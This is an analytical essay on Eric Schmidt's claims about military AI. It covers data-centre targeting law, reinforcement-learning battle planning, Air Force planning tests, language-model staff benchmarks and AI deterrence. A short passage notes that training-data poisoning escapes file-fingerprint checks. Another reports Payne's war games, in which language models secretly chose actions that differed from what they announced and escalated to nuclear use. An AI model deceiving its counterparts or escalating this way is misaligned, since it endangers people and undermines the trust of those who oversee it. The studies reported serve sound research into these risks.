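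An attacker can change a model's weights only by reaching the computer that stores them or the supply chain that delivers them. A zero-day in the right server could let an intruder change how a weapon picks targets without touching the weapon, which connects the two halves of Schmidt's speech. Defenders can record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and refuse to run any file that doesn't match it. This check detects later changes to the file, but not training data that was poisoned before the model was approved.

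### When a data centre is a legitimate target

Schmidt told the Munich audience that AI servers used by the military are legitimate targets. This is close to the law as a general rule, but too simple for most data centres.

The standard test for a military target comes from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts much the same definition. An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Even then, an attacker must take feasible precautions and must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the advantage.

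A server room that runs targeting software on a military base during a war easily passes the test. A commercial data centre is harder to judge, because the same building may hold an army's maps, a hospital's records and a bank's payments. Military use can make the building a target, but the attacker still has to weigh the harm to patients if the hospital loses its records. The advantage may also be small if the army can move its work to another data centre within minutes. A drone like the Hornet carries its model on board, so bombing the place where engineers trained it would not stop any attacks that day. It might delay the next version, but that is a much less definite advantage.

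In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Customers across the region lost services. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable. Whether these ones were lawful targets depends on what the servers were doing for the American military, which outsiders can't see, and on what the attacker knew about it.

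Besides guarding its servers, as Schmidt advised, an army could run its AI across many commercial data centres so that no single strike would stop it. But this would give the enemy a legal argument for attacking buildings that civilians depend on.

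## Whether a computer can prove that a battle plan will win

A computer can prove which plan is best in a small simulated battle, but the proof holds only for that simulation, where even the best plan may lose more often than it wins. In Munich, Schmidt went further and asked for a computer whose battle plan "we can prove will win in a series of iterations", according to The Sociable, though he also said more cautiously that reinforcement learning lets you "sort of prove what the optimal paths are". The results of military tests published by early December 2026 show how quickly software produces plans and whether those plans are workable, but not whether any plan beat an enemy who fought back.

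In a May 2025 talk, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, Schmidt had explained why he wanted such a computer. He imagined two opponents with a million drones each. He said no human could plan an attack or a defence on that scale without AI, and he expected reinforcement learning eventually to plan for both sides. He is surely right that no staff could direct a million drones one by one, but that doesn't mean reinforcement learning can find a winning plan for them.

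### How a computer learns a plan

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Someone first writes a simulator, a program that holds the map, the forces and the rules for what happens when they meet. At each step the battle is in some state, such as "two companies at the river, bridge intact", and the learning program picks from a list of actions, such as attack, wait or scout. The simulator works out the result and returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The designers decide what earns a reward, and might give 1 for taking a town and 0 for failing, or subtract something for every soldier lost.

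The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), a paper on combat simulations, defines a policy as the probability of choosing each possible action in each state. At first the choices are roughly random. The program plays the battle thousands or millions of times, and the training method gradually raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual. The program then plays again with the improved policy.

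In symbols, the aim is to find the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps in the battle, and E means the average over all the ways the battle could go under policy π. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If a win earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected total reward is the chance of winning, which may be low even for the best policy.

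### A game with two roads

Suppose an attacker can approach a town by a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attacker has to choose a road without knowing which one is guarded. The table shows his chance of winning.

| Attacker's plan | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Always go north | 30% | 80% |
| Always go south | 60% | 20% |
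| Go north 4 times in 9, at random | 47% | 47% |

If the attacker always goes north, the defender will guard the north and hold him to a 30% chance of winning. Always going south is worse, because the defender can hold him to 20%. He does better by choosing at random. If he goes north with probability p, he wins 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) of the time against a defender in the north, and 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) against one in the south. Raising p lowers the first chance and raises the second, so the chance he can guarantee is highest when the two are equal, at p = 4/9, where it is about 47%.

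This is a real proof, because the defender can hold any attacker to a 47% chance of winning by guarding the north two times in three, which means no other plan can guarantee more. Yet an attacker who follows the best plan loses 53% of the time. A general who fights the battle only once would, in effect, draw one of nine cards, four of them marked "north", to decide where to attack, and would probably lose. A plan can therefore be optimal, meaning that no other plan offers a better guarantee, and still lose.

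A program can also arrive at a worse plan that looks much better. Suppose its designers model the defender on records of past battles, such as those from Ukraine, in which he always guarded the south. The program wins 80% of its games on the north road and 20% on the south road, so it learns to always go north. More runs give the same 80%. Then the real defender notices the pattern and moves his troops, and the attacker's chance of winning falls to 30%.

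The usual remedy is to let the simulated defender learn too. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking military plans, cites it as evidence that this approach can work in complex games. In the two-road game, a learning defender would soon move north, and the attacker would start going south more often. With a suitable training method, their average choices would settle near the best mix for each side.

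But the simulated defender can only learn moves the designers put in the simulator. In Go that is enough, because the rules define every legal move. A real defender might mine the unguarded road or watch it with drones, and then the attacker's guarantee of 47% would no longer hold.

### What the simulator gets wrong

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Checking whether those assumptions describe a real battle requires evidence from outside the simulator. If the attacker runs his mixed plan 10,000 times in the simulator, the share of wins will usually be within one percentage point of 47%. But if the designers were too optimistic about the northern road, and his real chance against a defender there is 10% rather than the 30% they assumed, the same plan wins only 38% of the time when the defender guards the north. Another ten million simulator runs would not reveal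 the mistake.

Military simulators depend on many such numbers. *IFPV* reports that researchers mostly check plans with simulators whose designers have set the physics, the rules of combat and the behaviour of the units in advance. Some important things are missing altogether. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

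The fog of war is confusion about where everyone is or what they are doing. In the two-road game, suppose a scout reports which road the defender is guarding and is right four times in five. An attacker who always takes the other road now wins at least 54% of the time, up from 47%. If the defender uses decoys that make the scout wrong four times in five, the attacker's chance of winning can fall to 32%. An attacker who relied on a simulator that leaves out decoys would therefore trust the scout, which the real defender could exploit.

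Niewood suggested that AI might help by simulating the personalities of commanders and operators. This seems more promising for American officers, whom designers can watch and interview, than for Chinese ones. Designers can make a simulated Chinese general behave plausibly, but they can't know whether a real one would act that way, because China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe.

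Enemies also change. In the Milken Institute talk, Schmidt recalled the Pentagon's war games as "very civil" and said that real war doesn't work like that. He said that innovation in Ukraine takes three to six weeks, and that the Russians adopt a Ukrainian innovation within six. A plan that wins every simulated run against last month's Russian army might be out of date by the time of the attack. Updating the simulator would help, but somebody must first notice the change and collect data on it.

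The size of a battle also makes proof harder. If ten units each have five possible actions, there are almost ten million combinations for a single step. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning worked in small combat simulations but often performed poorly in larger ones. *IFPV* adds that training takes a great many simulated battles, which is a heavy burden when the situation keeps changing. In a large battle, the program usually returns a policy that did well against its training opponents, with no proof that it is the best available.

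Schmidt also wanted the computer to show its work step by step. The computer can replay every move of a simulated battle, but a learned policy is typically a neural network, and its numbers are not an argument that a general could check.

His idea is strongest for small, recurring problems, such as the drone routes that Ukraine's PRISMA system suggests. After 100 flights on similar routes, an army can tell whether a predicted success rate of 80% is really 50%. A general planning a major offensive gets one result, and can't tell from a defeat whether the prediction was wrong or he was unlucky.

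### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published more detail than most about its tests of planning software. It runs two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the summer of 2025, for DASH-2, six companies and one military team built programs to match a weapon and an aircraft to a target. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes.

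Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the tests, gave the example of a program that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud cover. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), only someone with the right expertise would catch such a subtle error.

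The Pentagon said the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' programs had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, 600 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid. An officer would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each.

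For DASH-3, that September, the programs had to write courses of action, the military's term for candidate plans. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best program's plans met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

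The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against typical human performance, and because the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best program had also reformatted all the data and translated the written briefing so that its software could use them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), which reports these details, also says that none of the programs was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is one of the 13 steps the Air Force sets out for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

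The Air Force, which wants this software, also judged the plans. A plan can be viable, with enough fuel and the right weapons, and still fail because the enemy counters it well. So the 97% figure doesn't measure the chance of winning. But if crews under pressure produce unworkable plans half the time, software could help them even if it is far from perfect.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these tools in a larger experiment called MASH. The software identified what crews could do about a target, chose the means, and added the supporting forces. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said the crew could now finish five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. The crews also evaluated the software themselves and gave feedback to developers sitting behind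 them, which is a good way to improve a tool but doesn't make the crews impartial judges of it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the data analysis was still under way.

Another DASH experiment, in July, was closer to the two-road problem. Its director, Colonel John Ohlund, said it focused on game theory and on decisions with "no perfect answer". Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures on how good the decisions were.

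In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) announced two larger projects, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. Agent Network started in June with three regional commands. Its agents scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises rigorous testing in the announcement but gives no results.

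Ender's Foundry may matter more for Schmidt's idea because the strategy calls for feedback between simulations and operations. If officers use that feedback to compare the simulator's predictions with what happened, they will learn which predictions to trust.

### Language models on the planning staff

Recent research on military planning also uses language models, which write a plan from documents instead of learning one through repeated play. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) calls AI that follows military procedure throughout the planning cycle "largely unexplored". Most measurements so far cover mission analysis, an early step in which a staff works out what problem it faces before anyone proposes a plan.

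*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this step. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and listed 1,257 points for grading the answers. In one crisis, American forces have to protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare for a possible change of regime. A good answer keeps the two operations separate so that the rescue does not look like the start of an invasion.

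The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right. Across the main group of sixteen models, answers covered 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. They did especially badly at looking ahead, covering 31% of the points about what the commander would need to know and 38% of those about when and where he would have to decide. An average answer also made about four of the mistakes on the experts' list. Most failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent document.

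Another language model graded the answers. On a sample of 190 verdicts, it agreed with the majority of four military planners somewhat better than the planners agreed with one another. The planners' agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so experts differ even about whether an answer has covered a given point. The test includes no answers by human staffs, who might also score well below 100%, especially under the same limit of 3,000 words. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, though the low scores do little to promote that software.

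In a small test at the US Army's staff college, fourteen students completed a mission analysis in about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, or roughly 70 person-hours against four. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) rated the AI version 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. On their scale, 100% meant an exact match with the students' work, so any difference could lower the AI version's score, even an improvement. They don't say who did the scoring. The AI version also lacked risk assessments, which they blame on gaps in the instructions they gave the agents.

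Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the 36% speedup applies to mission analysis, and the work was at least as good as that of control groups. The summary attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization", so the figure is best treated as the company's claim. In another paper, Scale AI calls American experiments in this field "small and disconnected". The company stands to benefit from more experiments, but the published tests fit that description.

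### Options, supplies and rehearsal

The evidence supports a smaller role for planning software than Schmidt described. It can produce options quickly. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. A program can work through many such combinations before a crew finishes its first. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A quick starting point is useful when time is short, and Schmidt said in 2025 that the American military's decision cycle mostly allows three to five minutes.

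Computers are even better suited to checking supplies, because they can sometimes prove that a plan will fail. Suppose a brigade's plan requires 400 tonnes of fuel a day, and the brigade has 30 trucks that each carry 10 tonnes and make one trip a day. The brigade will be 100 tonnes short each day whatever the enemy does. The proof still depends on the number of trucks being right, but counting trucks is easier than predicting what an enemy general will do.

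In an interview carried by George Washington University, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, listed logistics, planning, modelling and simulation as the uses of AI in fighting. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war with Iran, technical experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps for them.

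Simulation is also useful for rehearsal. Niewood said the Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in its war games, Losey reported. A simulated enemy that learns would quickly exploit a plan that always goes north, and the planners would discover the weakness before a real enemy did. Sometimes the simulated enemy will win only because of an error in the simulator, but the planners can check whether a real enemy could make the move that beat them, which is much easier than determining whether their plan will win.

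## Whether unpredictable algorithms deter war

Schmidt thinks that leaders will avoid an algorithmic war because they can't predict how it would go. The Sociable quotes him as saying that "you can't model what the algorithms are going to do", and that algorithmic warfare "should be extremely self-deterring because of that issue". Uncertainty can deter a leader from attacking, but it can also let him convince himself to launch an attack that he will lose. The experiments so far give Schmidt's idea little support, though none tests it directly.

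### The argument in four steps

Schmidt's fullest explanation is in the 2025 talk that the Milken Institute transcribed. He thought that his two opponents with a million drones each would be too scared to fight, and added that this view "may be naive". His argument seems to have four steps:

1. Both sides leave much of the fighting to algorithms.
2. Neither side can predict what the other's algorithms will do.
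3. So neither side can predict who would win or how much it would lose.
4. Leaders who can't predict this are too afraid to start a war.

The second step is plausible because outsiders can't inspect an enemy's software, and two learning systems may react to each other in ways nobody tested. The fourth step is a claim about human psychology, and Schmidt gave no evidence for it. In the same talk, he quoted a senior Pentagon official who feared that so much weaponry overhead would instead destabilise deterrence.

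The argument also conflicts with Schmidt's wish for a computer that proves a battle plan will win. If the computer worked, the outcome would be predictable and the fear would go away. If generals trusted a faulty one, they would attack with false confidence.

In May 2026 a moderator asked Schmidt what happens to deterrence when neither side can count the other's AI. According to the transcript *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he replied that military AI needs far more training data and suggested collecting it through drone competitions, but he didn't say what would happen to deterrence.

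### What the Cold War left to chance

In Munich, Schmidt contrasted his idea with the deterrence of the 1950s, which Henry Kissinger had described to him. That deterrence relied on counting weapons, which helped each side see that an attack would be suicidal. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's 1,000 nuclear warheads, the remaining 50 could still devastate dozens of cities. Strategists call this ability to hit back a second-strike capability.

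If the Soviet Union had seized a small piece of territory, an American threat to respond with all-out nuclear war would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have destroyed the United States too. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" that a country can instead threaten to do something that makes an unwanted war more likely, such as sending troops to a place where a small clash could get out of hand. Leaders then don't have to choose their own country's destruction, because the danger comes from events that neither side fully controls.

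Schelling's account gives Schmidt less support than it seems to, because in it both sides know how terrible the worst outcome is and are unsure only whether a crisis will lead to it. In Schmidt's scenario, the opponents don't know who would win, and an optimistic leader may see that as an opportunity.

### When uncertainty prevents an attack

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if an attack succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the average result is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. If the true chance is one half, an attack loses 5 on average, so a leader who knows the true chance holds back, but one who wrongly estimates it at 70% expects a gain of 1 and attacks.

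Uncertainty can also prevent an attack. If the true chance of success is 80%, a leader who knows this expects to gain 4 and attacks, while one who estimates it at 60% expects to lose 2 and holds back. So uncertainty prevents some attacks that would have succeeded and allows some that will fail. If leaders tend to be overconfident, it causes more wars than it prevents. Two rivals can also both believe they have a 70% chance of winning, although at least one must be wrong.

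A leader's mistakes matter much less when failure could be catastrophic.

| Cost of a failed attack | Chance of success needed before attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 200 | 95% |
| Usually 20, but 1,000 one time in ten | 92% |

The second row resembles an attack on a country that is sure to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The third is closer to Schelling's threat. In both cases, the leader who wrongly estimates 70% does not attack.

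Unpredictable algorithms would therefore deter war if leaders believed the algorithms might turn a limited war into a catastrophe. Doubt about who would win isn't enough. But relying on the risk of catastrophe is dangerous, because some leaders will attack anyway. If each attack carries a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten attacks is about 65%.

### Striking first, and striking too fast

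A leader who expects to lose by attacking may still attack if he expects to lose more by waiting. Suppose he knows that his chance of success is one half and that he would lose 5 on average by attacking. If he waits and the enemy strikes first, he loses 20. Attacking is then the better choice if he thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 25%. His rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether this spiral could trap two rational players who both understood it. Two sides that can't model each other's algorithms can't easily rule out a 25% risk.

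Machines could also escalate a conflict before anyone decides to. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, a program may record only a change of course when a fleet turns around, even if an enemy officer might recognise the turn as an offer to de-escalate.

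Threats are also hard to make credible if nobody knows what they would lead to. Schelling thought credibility depended partly on a leader's ability to communicate resolve and to limit his own future choices, as Kenneth Payne of King's College London explains in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). An enemy who hears "If you cross the river, our drones will destroy your bridges" knows what to avoid. A general who can't predict what his drones will do can't make that threat convincingly, or promise that they will stay away if the enemy doesn't cross. Without that promise, the enemy gains little by holding back.

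Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is a fair defence of ambiguity about when a country would respond, but the response itself is not ambiguous, since the effects of nuclear weapons are well known.

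Another reply is that drones and algorithms matter less than whether each side can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists accidents, speed and miscalculation by machines among the dangers, but concludes that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If those survive, the attacker still loses 200 in the example when an attack fails, and misjudging the enemy's drones is unlikely to start a war. That may reassure the nuclear powers about one another, but it doesn't protect countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine.

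### How people responded to an unknown AI

Real wars offer little evidence either way. The war with Iran is a poor test because Iran wasn't known to have AI comparable to its attackers'. Wars that leaders avoided out of fear are also hard to identify.

The closest thing to a test is a set of war games that CSIS ran in early 2023. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, describes how 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green State. Their nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was threatening one of Green's allies. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned how much Purple relied on AI.

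In the first round, before any fighting, the two groups chose about equally forceful responses on average. But the group facing an unknown AI made fewer of the mildest moves (4 against 10) and more medium-strength ones that tested the rival (23 against 14). In the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, this group hit back harder, with its players arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". Both groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

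Schmidt would have expected the players to be more cautious when they didn't know what the AI could do. But the organisers had decided Purple's moves in advance, so Purple attacked regardless of what the players did. The games therefore show how people respond to an attack, but not whether fear of an unknown AI would have stopped them from starting a war. With so few players and several comparisons, the difference in the third round could also be due to chance. CSIS itself concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

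### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne had language models play the leaders instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulator replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told it was an accident.

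In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. After moves at the nuclear level, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

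Being unpredictable also didn't seem to help much in the games. Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns and did what it had announced only half the time. Opponents distrusted it, and it won a third of its games, the fewest of the three models. When Gemini played against itself, the game reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and posturing. But two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, so predictability didn't guarantee restraint. Each of these pairings played only once.

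GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a time limit, often by escalating sharply near the end. This fits the calculation about striking first, since a bad gamble becomes attractive when the alternative is certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

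These results don't show what a frightened president would do. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the games begin in a crisis, so they can't show whether fear would have prevented one. The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after other moves.

Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Schmidt's argument depends on human fear, which a model may not imitate well. The results matter more if leaders start asking models for advice.

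### Secret zero-days

A country can show its enemies a missile and still use it later, but revealing a zero-day lets them fix the flaw it depends on. Suppose a government knows of an unpatched flaw in the software that runs a rival's railways. The rival will fix the flaw if the government describes it to make its threat believable, but can't take the flaw into account if the government keeps it secret.

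Secrecy can therefore cause the mistake in the worked example. An attacker may estimate a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, because the defender can use a secret flaw to stop the attacker's trains. The attacker would have held back if he had known about the flaw, so keeping it secret helps the defender in the war but does nothing to prevent it.

A government can hint that it has many zero-days, or reveal one to show that it can find others. If zero-days became as plentiful as Schmidt predicts, the government would lose less by giving one up, and its threats might become more credible. But AI would also help the rival find and fix the flaws. If a tenth of them stopped working each month, only about half would be left after six months. In a crisis, the government would have a reason to use them before the rival fixed them.

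Some players in the CSIS games considered a cyberattack but preferred a physical strike, partly because it was a visible signal. Others worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information. The most dangerous target is probably a nuclear command network. A country that finds an intruder there may fear it will soon be unable to retaliate, which gives it a reason to act at once. Secret zero-days therefore seem more likely to destabilise a crisis than to deter an attack.

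### Deterrence by sabotage

A year before the Munich speech, Schmidt had argued for a form of deterrence that depends on rivals watching each other. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper is about the race to build superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. The three men expected countries to sabotage any rival project that threatened their survival, first with covert attacks on the software and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

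The paper recommends inspections, discussions about which projects are unacceptable, and a clear order in which sabotage would escalate. In their defense of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". Schmidt, by contrast, expected in Munich that opacity would prevent war.

His Munich advice to protect military AI servers is also hard to reconcile with the proposal's advice not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Both can be right, because running a drone force and building a superintelligence are different activities, but a government couldn't follow both at a data centre used for both purposes.

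The main objections concern whether the threat would work and whether governments would know when to carry it out:

- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.
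- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal admits. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem.
- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that he and Oscar Delaney doubt whether countries could reliably retaliate or identify a saboteur. They reply that neither is necessary, because the sabotage itself stops the project.

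That last reply shows why mistakes would be dangerous. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage would come before one, so a government that overestimated a rival's progress could start a needless conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and stronger defences to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want the United States to prepare to withstand any outcome without trying to slow AI down.

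### Nuclear command and the talks with China

Schmidt makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he wants people to control. He gave Gardels the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer warned of five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds, so he reported a malfunction. Satellite sensors had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov got this right because he had a good idea of how the Americans would behave. If nobody could have predicted the enemy's behavior, he would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm.

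Schmidt also fears that AI will get better at finding the submarines and mobile launchers that countries keep hidden for a second strike. In the worked example, the attacker's loss from a failed attack would then fall from 200 towards 20, and a leader would need much less confidence before attacking. He thinks the United States, China and Russia should be discussing this now.

He has pursued such talks himself. In 2023 he and Kissinger visited Beijing to urge President Xi Jinping to reach an agreement with the United States on AI in nuclear strike decisions, according to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

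Two years later, President Trump and Xi apparently extended this principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Eight days later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

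The wording is vague. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that he supervises a thousand drones, and a clash between two drone patrols might not count as "major" until it had started a war. Neither country can easily check whether a person approved the other's strikes. In *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt compared agreements on powerful AI to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, because each party can gain by breaking its promise.

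CSIS suggests that arms control should focus less on counting weapons and more on rules restricting attacks on targets such as the networks a nuclear rival uses to make decisions. Such rules would be easier to check, though still not easy, because a country is more likely to notice an attack on its own command network than a rival's decision to stop requiring human approval.
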